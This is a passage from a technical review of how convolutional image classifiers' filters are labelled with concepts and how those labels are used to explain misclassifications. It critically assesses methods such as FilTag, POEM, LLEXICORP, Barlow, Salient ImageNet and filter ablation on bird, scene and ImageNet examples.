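(Guo and his co-authors also normalise the contributions, a step this formula omits.) The program puts the five attributes with the highest values into a fixed template, "This is a Tree Sparrow because it has ...". Because the weights $w(c,k)$ depend on the class, the program can write one sentence for the true class and another for the predicted class from the same photograph.

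The numbered formulas in Guo and Farrell have products where Guo and colleagues have sums, although a sum also appears in Guo and Farrell's text. The program cannot have calculated the products, because in a product over all filters, the contributions form a factor that is the same for every attribute and so cannot affect the ranking. Every photograph would get the same five attributes, whatever the class, but the published sentences differ.

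The sum has its own weakness because it favours common attributes. Suppose one attribute occurs in 1,000 of 6,000 photographs with an average activation of 1, and another occurs in 50 photographs with an average activation of 5. The sums are 1,000 and 250. The correction for rarity multiplies them by about 1.8 and 4.8, giving 1,800 and 1,200. The common attribute still ranks higher, although the filter responds five times as strongly to the rare one. Guo and Farrell report that "black crown" was among the top ten attributes of 179 filters, more than any other attribute, and was also the most frequent in the captions. Many filters may detect black crowns, but the formula could produce the same result even if they don't.

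The method also ignores where a filter responds. If a filter detects heads, every attribute in the caption gets equal credit, including those of the wings and feet. Guo and his co-authors recognise this and rely on the large number of photographs to cancel out the wrong attributes. That works less well for attributes that nearly always occur together, such as the head and wing colours of one species.

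They also suggest that filters can correct one another. If one filter responds to both blue heads and black heads, and another responds only to blue heads, then "black head" should become more likely when only the first filter activates. The reasoning is sensible, but the formula does not implement it. An inactive filter contributes zero, so "blue head" and "black head" keep whatever probabilities the active filter gave them.

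### The three bird cases

Guo and colleagues generated sentences for all the misclassified photographs and picked out three to illustrate common kinds of error.

In one example, the network classified a Tree Sparrow as a Chipping Sparrow. The sentences for both species mentioned a white breast, a short beak and a brown and red crown. The Tree Sparrow sentence also included "black throat", while the Chipping Sparrow sentence included "long tail". The researchers concluded that the network had wrongly treated a long tail as a distinguishing feature. Bird guides separate the species by the colour of the stripe through the eye, a spot on the breast and a two-coloured bill, and neither sentence mentions these. Guo and his co-authors say the most common source of error in the dataset is failure to find the right features.

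The difference between the two sentences is a reasonable clue, but it does not measure the effect of the tail. An attribute can reach the top five for one class and come sixth for the other with almost the same value. The program could have subtracted the two sets of values, as in the score gap. Even a large difference would not show whether the filters had responded to the tail or to something that often goes with "long tail" in the captions. Painting out the tail would test this directly.

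In another case, the network classified a Seaside Sparrow as a Blue Grosbeak. The sentence for Blue Grosbeak included a blue head and a partly blue crown, and the researchers inferred that the image's poor quality had activated filters for these colours. They may be right, but the class weights could put "blue head" into the sentence even if the filters responded only weakly, because a Blue Grosbeak's score presumably depends heavily on blue. The sentence for Seaside Sparrow, which the program generated from the same activations, mentioned a yellow crown and eyebrow. To show that image quality caused the error, the researchers would have to compare the activations with those for a clear photograph of a similar sparrow, or correct the colours and run the network again.

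In the last case, the error was in the dataset's label, not the network's output. The dataset gave the class as Yellow-bellied Flycatcher, but the network output Yellow Warbler, with a yellow head and crown among its attributes, and a bird expert agreed with the network. According to earlier work that Guo and Farrell cite, about 4 per cent of the dataset's class labels are wrong. Their ResNet-50 classified 81.6 per cent of 5,797 test photographs correctly, leaving about 1,070 apparent errors. If 4 per cent of the test labels are wrong, about 230 photographs are mislabelled, which could account for up to a fifth of those errors.

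In this case the expert settled the question, and the sentence was only a reason to ask. The program also produced a fluent sentence for the flycatcher, mentioning a red crown and a grey head, because it can write a sentence for any class.

### Ratings of the sentences

Guo and colleagues compared the sentences with the human captions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. The average score was 0.415 for correctly classified photographs and 0.381 for misclassified ones. They had expected the explanations of errors to be noisier and therefore less accurate.

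A lower score does not mean that an explanation of an error is bad, because BLEU measures how well a sentence describes the bird. If a network responded to a brown sparrow as though it had a blue head, the true explanation should mention a blue head and so disagree with the caption. The two averages are also close, so most of the wording suited the misclassified birds about as well as the others.

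Guo and Farrell asked paid raters which attributes were present in most of the highlighted regions of a filter's strongest images. The raters accepted 80.1 per cent of the top five attributes. They separately rated the attributes in the explanations of individual photographs and accepted 75.8 per cent:

| Rank of the attribute | Accepted for the filter | Accepted for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
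| 1 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 66.4% |
| 5 | 53.2% | 51.9% |

The first three attributes are fairly reliable by this standard, while the fifth is right only about half the time. The template presents all five in the same way, so a reader cannot tell that the last is much less certain. It would have been better to print only the first three, or to show each attribute's probability.

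Raters accepted 76.3 per cent of the attributes for correctly classified photographs and 73.8 per cent for misclassified ones. Guo and Farrell take this as a sign that the network learns better features for the photographs it classifies correctly. The difference is only 2.5 percentage points, and the ratings, like BLEU, measure whether an attribute fits the picture rather than whether it changed the network's output.

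When Guo and Farrell asked people to choose between sentences and heatmaps, 41.5 per cent preferred the sentences and found them more informative. They present this as support for text as an alternative or addition to pictures, which seems fair, since most people did not prefer the sentences. The preference is also weak evidence of accuracy, because people can enjoy reading an explanation that gives the wrong cause.

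### When the label is the name of a class

Captions are expensive, but every training set comes with class names. Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, use these names as labels in a method called FilTag:

1. Average each filter's activation over all the images of a class, after scaling the activations in each layer to the range from 0 to 1.
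2. For each class, find the filters in the layer with the highest averages, either a fixed number or a fixed percentage.
3. Tag those filters with the name of the class.

A filter can have several tags, which together sometimes suggest a visual property. One filter in VGG-16 had the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", which suggest a black and yellow pattern. Another had "table lamp", "yurt" and "lampshade", which are all roughly trapezoidal. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 100 filters by hand and reported that 88 per cent had tags with something in common.

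To check the tags against individual images, Nguyen and her co-authors counted how often an image's class was among the most frequent tags of the filters that the image activated most. When each class tagged a quarter of the filters, the image's class was among the top 50 tags for 80 per cent of the test images, far above the 5 per cent expected by chance with 1,000 classes. But the average filter then has 250 tags, too many for anyone to see what they share. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off, and used only the most active filter per class for the readable examples.

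They used the tags to explain two errors. In one photograph from the class "mortarboard", a flat academic cap, the network gave "academic gown" a probability of 83.8 per cent and "mortarboard" 16.2 per cent. Both objects were in the picture, and filters with both tags were active. This plausibly explains why the probability was split between the two classes, but not why "academic gown" received the larger share, because the same explanation would fit equally well if the network had output "mortarboard". The case is also barely an error, because the dataset allows only one class for a photograph that shows two.

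In the other case, VGG-16 classified an old computer as a cash machine with 99 per cent confidence. The active filters mostly had the tag "cash machine", followed by "screen", "CD player" and "file". Nguyen and colleagues explain that most training photographs of computers show modern machines from the front, while this was an old machine seen from the side. They recommend adding more photographs of old computers from that angle. The advice may be good, but it came from looking at the photograph and knowing the training data, since none of the tags refers to age or angle.

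Class names explain less than properties because they nearly repeat the prediction. A filter has the tag "cash machine" because photographs of cash machines activate it, and the network learned to recognise cash machines from such activations. Almost any image that the network classifies as a cash machine will therefore activate filters with that tag, which makes the explanation circular. Labelling a stripe filter "zebra" would create the same problem. A property such as "striped" gives the reader something to check, by changing the shadow, and something to correct in the training data. Nguyen and her co-authors list this as a limitation, since the tags do not name parts such as ears, wings or legs. They hope to find the common properties with ConceptNet, a database of relations between words.

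A language model can also guess what a set of classes has in common, but the shared property may not be visible. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) studies a network whose units are either on or off. The researchers gave a language model only the names of the classes that switched a unit on and of those that left it off. For one unit, the model contrasted birds that forage in woodland with aquatic, marine and aerial species, which the researchers consider highly consistent with the images. But the network receives only pixels, so the unit may detect brown feathers, leaves or a bird's posture. The researchers used these labels to explain why the network misclassified a photograph of a Bewick's wren, in which three of the five most important units were on. Someone trying to correct the error would need to know what in the photograph those units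 had responded to, which an ecological category does not identify.

### Checking the label against the photograph

Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2022), in *POEM*, check whether the concept is actually in the photograph before they use it in an explanation. Their tool first labels the filters in the last convolutional layer with a newer version of Network Dissection, in which a trained segmentation model outlines the concepts instead of human annotators. It then links a concept to an image only if three conditions hold:

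- The segmentation model finds the concept in the image.
- A filter with that label has a high activation somewhere in the image, for example in its top 1 per cent.
- The concept covers at least half of the area where the filter responds strongly.

These conditions would prevent some of the mistakes described earlier. If a keyboard set off a filter labelled "striped", the segmentation model would probably find no stripes there, and POEM would not link the concept to the image. The slatted shadow is a harder case because the segmentation model might label it "striped", or it might outline only the horse, in which case POEM would omit the real cause.

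POEM next searches for rules that connect concepts with predictions. Dadvar and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 network that distinguished bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms with 92.4 per cent accuracy. One rule was "if bed then bedroom". It has three measurements:

| Measurement | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Support | images linked to "bed" | 19% |
| Confidence | share of those images that the network classified as bedrooms | 99% |
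| Accuracy | share of those predictions that matched the dataset | 99% |

A user can open the images that break a rule. For the rule connecting tiles with kitchens, the model predicted a class other than kitchen for 14 per cent of the images with tiles. These might be tiled living rooms or bedrooms, photographs with the wrong label, or scenes that are hard to classify. A user can also view images that match a rule but are labelled as another class in the dataset. These would include a living room classified as a bedroom because of a sofa bed, or a bedroom mistakenly labelled "living room".

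Rules help show whether a single error fits a general pattern. The misclassified horse does if "striped" leads to "zebra" in 99 per cent of images, but if it does so in only 40 per cent, something else in the photograph probably mattered too.

Dadvar and colleagues argue that their rules are more than correlations between objects and rooms, because the conditions require the filters to respond to the objects. This is an improvement, but none of the conditions involves the class weights. Suppose the "bed" filter had the same weight for all three rooms and the network recognised bedrooms by their pillows and lamps. Beds would still be present, the filter would still respond to them, and the network would still output "bedroom" nearly every time. The rule would have the same 99 per cent confidence, although the filter did not affect the choice of room. Adding a fourth condition on the filter's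 term in the score gap would fix this, at least in a network whose last layer is a weighted sum.

### Relevance scores as fluent text

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) combines concept relevance propagation with GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images. For each prediction, relevance propagation finds the five most relevant filters in a layer of VGG-16. GPT-4o names the pattern shared by each filter's example images. In a separate step, it uses the original photograph, the filter's heatmap, the relevance score, the label and the predicted class to explain how the pattern relates to the prediction. Finally, it summarizes the five explanations without seeing the images again, which should keep it from adding new details.

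For a photograph of a lizard that the network classified as an American chameleon, the five labels and their relevance were:

| Label | Relevance |
|---|---|
| lizards | 40.62% |
| elongated shapes with distinct edges | 21.35% |
| elongated green leaves or stems | 21.29% |
| rough, scaly texture | 8.60% |
| circular holes or openings | 8.14% |

The example images for "circular holes" included cassette reels and birdhouses, and according to the text, the filter responded to the lizard's round eye. The percentages add up to 100, so they are evidently shares of the five filters' combined relevance. They do not show how much the prediction depended on the layer's other filters, though a reader could easily take them as a complete account.

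For a picture of a cheeseburger, GPT-4o labelled the third most relevant filter as wooden cylindrical objects in parallel. The heatmap was bright over some French fries. GPT-4o's explanation was that the fries have a similar shape and often come with cheeseburgers, which made the network more confident. This is quite likely, and the label alone would have been baffling. But the explanation relies on GPT-4o's knowledge of food, and nobody tested it by removing the fries to see whether the score fell.

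The instructions make GPT-4o more likely to give a sensible explanation than a true one. They list several ways a pattern might relate to the image, including a direct match, a shared visual feature and frequent co-occurrence. If the labelled concept is missing from the image, GPT-4o must still check whether it often accompanies what is there. It should report a misidentification only if no relation fits, and the instructions then tell it that the concept is not relevant to the prediction. This contradicts the filter's high relevance score, which is why it was selected. Someone explaining an error wants to find filters that respond to something they should not and raise the class score. The instructions do have a separate category for concepts unrelated to the predicted class, which they describe as a possible problem in the model.

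For the horse, GPT-4o would be given the network's output, "zebra", and a highly relevant "striped" filter. It would probably write that stripes are a defining feature of zebras. "Horse body" would also appear, because it contributed 1.5 to the "zebra" score, and GPT-4o might add that zebras have horse-like bodies. Each statement would be reasonable, but the summary could leave the reader thinking that the photograph showed a zebra. Giving GPT-4o the true class and the terms in the score gap would explain errors better.

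Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations for eight images. The volunteers agreed that 78 per cent of the labels described a common pattern in the example images, and that 67 per cent of the explanations for a pattern's presence were reasonable. They called the explanation useful in 92 per cent of answers for the most relevant filter in each image, but in only 56 to 58 per cent for the other four filters. They found 75 per cent of the summaries helpful. These ratings measure how convincing the text was. The volunteers could not tell whether a filter had changed the output, so a plausible but false explanation could have received the same ratings.

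### How much a chosen case can prove

A well-chosen case can prove that something is possible. The flycatcher photograph alone shows that at least one apparent error in the bird dataset came from a wrong label. A case can also disprove a general claim. Achtibat and colleagues found filters with similar activations and opposite effects, so similar responses do not always play the same role.

Cases are much weaker evidence that a method usually finds the true cause, because researchers choose which ones to publish. Guo and his co-authors had about a thousand errors to choose from. Even if only one explanation in fifty sounded convincing by luck, they would have about twenty good examples. A reader who sees "long tail" beside a sparrow with a long tail will also tend to accept the explanation, and may not ask whether the same phrase appears in the explanations of hundreds of correct predictions.

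A simple control would show how much of the explanations' persuasiveness comes from the reader. Researchers could shuffle the labels among the filters, generate new explanations for the same errors, and ask people to pick out the originals. Many shuffled explanations for bird images would probably still sound acceptable, since most birds have a short beak and some white or black on them. If people could not tell the two sets apart, the persuasiveness of the originals would not be evidence that the labels are accurate.

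Predictions made in advance would be more informative. If the explanation of the Tree Sparrow is right, painting out the tail should reduce the lead of "Chipping Sparrow", and painting out an equally large piece of the wing should have less effect. In the invented example, the numbers imply that the network will output "horse" once the "striped" activation falls below 1.0. An explanation that passes a test it could have failed deserves more confidence than one that only fits the photograph.

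## Finding errors that share a cause

A network may misclassify one photograph of a horse for a reason that never recurs. To find out whether stripes regularly go with errors, researchers can record a filter's activation for many photographs, then compare the error rate where the filter responds strongly with the rate where it does not. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of horses, and a strong response means an activation above 2:

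| Activation of the "striped" filter | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 or below | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% |

Errors are five times as common among images that trigger a strong response from the filter, but this group contains only 30 of the 84 errors, or 36 per cent. This share is called the error coverage. Even if stripes caused the whole difference in error rates, removing their effect would lower the group's rate to 6 per cent and prevent 24 errors, leaving 60 to be explained another way.

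The result depends on which photographs researchers count. If they instead counted every photograph the network called "zebra", the "striped" filter would probably be active in nearly all of them, so its activation would hardly distinguish correct classifications from errors.

### Searching for groups with many errors

Singla, Nushi and colleagues automated the comparison in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020). Their method, called Barlow, works as follows:

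1. Take all the photographs of one class, or all those that the network assigned to it, and mark each as right or wrong.
2. Run them through a second network and record the average activation of each filter in its last convolutional layer.
3. Keep the 20 filters whose activations give the most information about which photographs are errors.
4. Fit a decision tree, which looks for the filter and threshold that best separate errors from correct answers. It can split the resulting groups again, up to three levels deep.
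5. Show people pictures of what the chosen filters respond to, so that they can name them.

The second network is a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations. During training, a program looks for the slight change to each image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the changed image. The filters of such networks are easier to interpret. Altering a photograph to make a filter respond more strongly produces a recognisable exaggeration of the pattern instead of what looks like noise. For one filter, heatmaps covered a monkey's body in one picture, its tail in another and its face in a third, but the exaggerated images showed that the filter responded to limbs and tails.

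The second network's filters show what is in the photographs, but the network that made the errors may have no equivalent filters. Barlow therefore cannot calculate how much a filter contributed to the wrong class score.

Singla and his co-authors applied Barlow to an ordinary ResNet-50, using one split per tree. These are some of the groups they found (the error rates for the remaining photographs follow from their published figures):

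| Photographs | Filter and response | Error rate in the group | Error rate in the rest | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled purse | buckle, weak | 41.8% | 21.0% | 64% |
| Labelled monastery | greenery, weak | 63.5% | 31.8% | 35% |
| Labelled tiger cat | close-up of face, weak | 87.5% | 36.9% | 45% |
| Labelled baseball | stitching, weak | 30.3% | 0.5% | 97% |
| Labelled maillot (a swimsuit) | water, strong | 75.6% | 58.9% | 48% |
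| Classified as Rhodesian ridgeback | dog collar, weak | 31.8% | 16.3% | 46% |

A collar is not part of a dog, so the ridgeback group suggests a spurious feature, one that often appears with the class in the training images but does not define it. A buckle is part of many purses, but the researchers suspect that the network gives it too much importance. The baseball group contains about a third of the photographs and nearly all the errors, which makes it the most striking group.

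All but one of the 44 groups in the paper's appendix involve a weak response, as in the earlier example of the missing mane. The horse in slatted shadow is the opposite case, and Barlow would probably have more trouble finding it. Few horses stand in striped shadow, so the "striped" filter gives little information about errors across the whole class.

The exception is water in photographs of maillots. But *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) points out that ImageNet has two classes called "maillot". Some of these errors may be confusion between the two, which might happen more often in beach photographs.

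### Whether people agreed on the names

Singla and his team paid 312 people to describe 1,200 filters, with five people assigned to nearly every filter. For each filter, the participants saw the images that activated it most strongly, along with heatmaps and exaggerated images. The average ratings for ease of description and for confidence were both above 3 for more than 800 filters, on scales where higher was better. When asked which view helped most, participants chose the heatmaps in 43 per cent of answers, the exaggerated images in 18 per cent and both in 32 per cent.

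People who found a filter easy to describe could still describe it differently. Descriptions of one such filter, in the class "scuba diver", included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". A group of errors can therefore share a cause even when the name of the filter is little more than a guess.

### Well-explained filters and accuracy

Mu and Andreas used similar counts to compare filters. Their scene classifier was somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated filters with better-fitting formulas. The correlation was 0.31, so a formula's fit accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in accuracy between filters. The correlation may arise partly because distinctive scenes are easy both to classify and to describe in a formula.

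The relation reversed, with a correlation of −0.60, in a small language model that reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many of its best-explained units followed crude rules about words. One responded when the first sentence mentioned a man and the second did not, and it made the answer "contradiction" more likely. Mu and Andreas reason that a unit which a simple rule describes well is probably using a shortcut, since the real task is more complicated. An accurate label therefore does not imply that a filter helps the network, and in the image classifier, a filter with a perfect score for "striped" could still cause errors on horses.

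### Core and spurious features

A search among errors misses features that make a network right for the wrong reason. If every horse in the dataset stands on grass, a network could recognise them all by the grass and make no errors. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore ignored errors when selecting filters and took the five with the highest average contribution to each class's score, again in a network trained to resist small perturbations. Five people then judged whether each filter responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as core if most chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose either of the others.

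Of the 1,160 class-filter pairs, 160 were spurious, and these came from 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

Singla and Feizi also tested whether ordinary networks depended on these features, by adding noise to the parts of the photograph where each filter responded. A ResNet-50 classified 95.4 per cent of their photographs of drakes correctly. Noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. This is better evidence than a count, because the researchers changed the photograph and observed the effect. But the drake is an extreme case. Averaged over classes, noise in core regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise in spurious ones.

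Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the dataset to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 pairs were spurious, across 357 classes. They also asked people whether each filter highlighted the same thing across a wider set of photographs. People said yes for 96 per cent of the core features but only 87 per cent of the spurious ones, so the spurious annotations are somewhat less reliable.

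The same filter can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a filter that seems to detect mountains is core for "volcano" and spurious for "ski". This limits what we can learn about errors from the dataset. A "striped" filter would count as core for "zebra" and would very likely not be among the five most important filters for a horse class. We then couldn't tell from the annotations that stripes cause the model to misclassify horses as zebras.

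Neuhaus and colleagues object to using single filters. For "hummingbird", they found that the five most important filters all picked out similar photographs and missed an obvious spurious feature, the bird feeder. They instead used weighted combinations of filters, chosen to capture how photographs within a class differ, and found 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

They then collected photographs that showed only the spurious feature. Four networks classified pictures of feeders as hummingbirds, even when the only animals on the feeder were bees. This shows that a feeder can be enough to cause the error, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. Their published dataset has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. It includes a photograph only if at least two of the four networks misclassified it in this way.

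Later work has extended the approach to other networks and to automatic labels. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) identifies ImageNet classes in which different transformers rely strongly on non-core features for many images. In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues used Salient ImageNet to compare labels from two automatic methods, LINE and DEXTER. For one filter, LINE produced "golfcart" and DEXTER produced "tractor". Such differences matter if people use the label to decide whether a feature belongs to a class.

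### When something else explains the association

A feature that occurs with a higher error rate does not necessarily cause the errors. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, for example, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) ranked the photographs in each class by how strongly the class's spurious filters responded, then compared the accuracy of 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked photographs. Accuracy was usually 10 to 30 per cent lower when the spurious features were absent, as one would expect if the networks relied on them.

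In 15.7 per cent of the classes, the networks did worse when the features were present. For the class "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 per cent lower on the photographs that produced the strongest responses in a filter for car bodies. Many of these photographs show a whole car, so a network that outputs a type of car describes the picture correctly but is marked wrong. In the five classes with the largest drops in accuracy, 80 per cent of the photographs with the strongest responses contained objects from several classes, compared with 8 per cent of those with the weakest.

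The same thing could explain the invented table, in which case the "striped" filter would be working properly. Suppose 25 of the 100 photographs with strong responses show a horse beside a real zebra, and the network outputs "zebra" for 24 of them. The other 75 photographs then contain only 6 errors, a rate of 8 per cent, which is close to the 6 per cent among photographs with weak responses.

Researchers can check for alternative explanations by comparing photographs that are alike in other respects, such as those with only one animal, but only if someone has already thought of those explanations. Singla, Nushi and their co-authors describe Barlow's analysis as correlational and name causal studies as a next step.

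### The worst of 2,048 filters

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 filters. If researchers test all of them and report the one with the highest error rate, that rate can be high by chance alone.

If no filter were related to the 84 errors among the 1,000 horse photographs, each filter's 100 strongest photographs would contain 8.4 errors on average. Across 2,048 independent filters, the highest count would typically be about 18. The observed count of 30 is far above that, so the number of filters searched would not explain the "striped" result.

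When a class has few photographs, some filters will have high error rates by chance. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. If 4 of the 50 are errors, the probability that an unrelated filter has at least 3 of them among the ten photographs that activate it most strongly is about 2.2 per cent. Around 45 of the 2,048 filters would therefore have error rates of 30 per cent or more in their top ten by chance. Someone who looked only at these filters would probably find one with a plausible label.

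Barlow partly avoids this problem by using the training set, which has about 1,300 photographs per class. The difference between purses with and without a strong "buckle" response is roughly eight times its standard error, too large for the search to have produced by chance. But the network learned from these photographs, so its errors on them may not resemble its errors on new ones.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, show how much the choice of photographs can matter. For each class, they compare a filter's median activation in misclassified and correctly classified photographs. They switch off the filters with a higher median among the errors and retrain the final layer. They tested this on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matches the bird. Accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 92.2 per cent when they chose the filters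 using held-out photographs, but 78.0 per cent when they used the training photographs. They suggest that the network may have memorised patterns in the training set.

Their rule accepts any positive difference, so about half of all unrelated filters would qualify for a given class by chance. This may do little harm in retraining, where the remaining filters can compensate, but it would make the rule a poor basis for explaining errors.

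Researchers can guard against chance findings by searching for the worst filter in one half of the photographs and recalculating its error rate in the other half. A difference that came from luck will mostly disappear. They can also shuffle the right and wrong marks among the photographs and repeat the entire search many times, including the choice of threshold. If the shuffled data often produce a group with an error rate as high as the original's, there is no good evidence that the filter's label explains the errors.

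## Switching filters off and changing the image

Researchers can test whether a filter's response caused errors by changing the response and checking whether the network's output changes too. Counting errors cannot establish this. One way to change the response is to switch the filter off inside the network, which is called ablation. The other is to alter the photograph so that the filter responds differently.

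In a network that ends in an average and a weighted sum, the score gap already shows how ablating a filter in the last convolutional layer would change the scores for a single photograph. Ablation is more useful in earlier layers, in networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16 that end in several fully connected layers, and for measuring a filter's effect over thousands of photographs.

### Switching off one filter

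In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues switched off a filter that responds to beds, in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 200 test photographs per class, those two classes had about 76 more errors, while the net increase over all 73,000 photographs was roughly 150.

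Removing a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points, and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the filters in the layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Chance does not explain why the classes that lost accuracy match the pictures that activate the filter, although the largest of 365 losses will always be partly due to chance. The few classes on which accuracy rose slightly had no obvious connection with the filter.

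Zhou and his co-authors also tested whether a filter's match with named concepts predicts which class its removal would harm most. They trained a simple program to make this prediction from each filter's IoU with every Broden concept, using the filters of three copies of the network. On the filters of two further copies, the program was right 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that the concepts a filter matches are related to its effects. However, Broden's concepts include scenes, so some of the predictions were easy, such as linking a filter that matches "bedroom" pictures to the class "bedroom". The program also used each filter's full list of IoU scores, which contains far more information than a one-word label.

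### The filters that matter for "ski resort"

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of filters from a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scenes. They labelled the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer with the version of Network Dissection that uses a segmentation model. They then switched off one filter at a time to find which mattered most for each class. For "ski resort", the top four filters had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

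| Filters switched off | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column shows the accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so chance is 50 per cent. If the network almost never labels other scenes "ski resort", an accuracy of 81.4 per cent means it recognised about 63 per cent of the ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognised about 28 per cent with the top four filters switched off and 7 per cent with the top twenty switched off.

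Other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's 20 most important filters lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and his co-authors ranked the filters for "ski resort" on training photographs and tested the removal of groups of filters on new ones, so the drop in accuracy is not just the result of picking the filters whose removal happened to do most harm on the test set.

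The labels seem to suit a ski resort, but houses and trees also suit many other scenes, and the labels were not used to choose the filters. Choosing filters by their labels and predicting the result in advance is a harder test. The MILAN researchers did choose filters by label when they switched off those sensitive to text.

A separate test supports the general meaning of at least one label in a way that ablation cannot. Bau and colleagues used a filter labelled "airplane" to pick out aircraft in ImageNet, a dataset the network had not trained on. A simple threshold on the filter's activation separated the two aircraft classes from the others with 85.6 per cent accuracy (again with chance at 50), although the filter's IoU with "airplane" was only 0.09.

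### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for people to see, to make a network misclassify it. Because the original is available, researchers can measure how much each filter's activation changed.

Bau and colleagues took a photograph that VGG-16 had correctly classified as a ski resort and altered it until the output was "bedroom". They compared the activations of eight filters, the four most important for each class. The filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less to the altered image, while those for beds, people's heads and sofas responded more, in places where the photograph showed none of these things. In 1,000 images altered to produce various wrong classes, the filters whose activations changed most were also the most important to the original and intended classes.

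The labels help describe how the network arrived at "bedroom", but they are misleading about the photograph, which contains no bed. The "bed" filter responded to a pattern too faint for people to notice. Someone who knew only the label might look for a bed-like shape in the snow.

The result for the 1,000 images is also less surprising given how the images were altered. The program searches for changes that raise the wrong class's score above the true one's, so it is likely to affect the filters that matter most to those scores, whether or not their labels are accurate. A more direct test would give the network the altered image but reset the eight filters' activations to their values for the original image. If the output returned to "ski resort", those filters would account for the error.

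### Finding the layer where two images diverge

Comparing filters in one layer does not show where in the network the change began. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich, 2021) describes a visual tool for finding that point. At each layer, the tool reduces an image's activations to a single number, with similar activations getting similar numbers. These numbers form the image's activation profile, which is drawn as a line through the layers. Users can compare the lines for the original and altered images with those for ordinary images of several classes. One number per layer cannot preserve all the differences between images, and the plot also depends on which images are included.

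Their simplest example is a network with four convolutional layers that recognises handwritten digits. It classified a 0 correctly but mistook an altered version for a 9. The two lines stayed close through the second layer and separated at the third. In that layer, the altered image produced weaker responses to curves at the lower left and stronger responses to vertical, branching strokes on the right. Four of the layer's 16 filters changed in the same direction as the usual difference between a 0 and a 9. Some others changed just as noticeably, with no apparent effect on the choice between the two digits.

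The tool gave a similar result for MobileNet V2, a much deeper network. The network classified a photograph of a giant panda correctly with 93 per cent confidence, but classified an altered version as a kelpie, a breed of dog, with 99 per cent confidence. The lines separated only in a late group of layers. Cantareira and colleagues listed the 20 filters that changed most in one of these layers and singled out four that also responded strongly.

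They illustrated the filters with generated pictures instead of labelling them in words. They also warn that the filters with the largest changes may not be responsible for the classification. Activation profiles therefore narrow down which filters to test, but researchers still need to switch filters off or restore their original activations to find the cause.

### Pasting in what the label names

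Mu and Andreas used their formulas to design errors. They looked for filters with large weights for a scene class in ResNet-18, and chose some whose formulas included things that do not belong in that scene. They then altered photographs to make these filters respond more or less strongly:

| Photograph | Change | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole | water turned blue | grotto |
| Corridor | igloo pasted in | clean room |
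| Street | cradle pasted in | fire escape |
| Forest path | laundry machines pasted in | viaduct |

One filter that contributed to "swimming hole" detected water that was not blue, so turning the water blue should have weakened its response. A filter that contributed to "clean room" also detected ice and igloos. The cradle is a less obvious choice, but it makes sense if the filter detects vertical rails, like one filter whose formula combined cradles with fire escapes.

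These were predictions made in advance, since the formula indicated both what to change and which of 365 classes would result. But the examples were selected, and the changes did not always have the intended effect. If the pasted object was too small, the network usually still predicted the original class. The igloo worked at most sizes and positions, but the cradle was less reliable, and the laundry machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct".

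Mu and Andreas also tried the altered photographs on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained on the same scenes. Blue water led many of the networks to predict "grotto", which they take as a sign of bias in the training photographs. The igloo did not have the same effect across networks, so they attribute that error to the ResNet-18 they studied.

A pasted object changes the responses of many filters and suppresses some of them. *What is Missing?* (2026) tested this in the last layers of several networks by inserting the patches that activated each filter least. Compared with random patches, these patches significantly changed the activations of all 512 filters in VGG-19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. The igloo may therefore have weakened filters that supported "corridor" as well as strengthened the one that supported "clean room".

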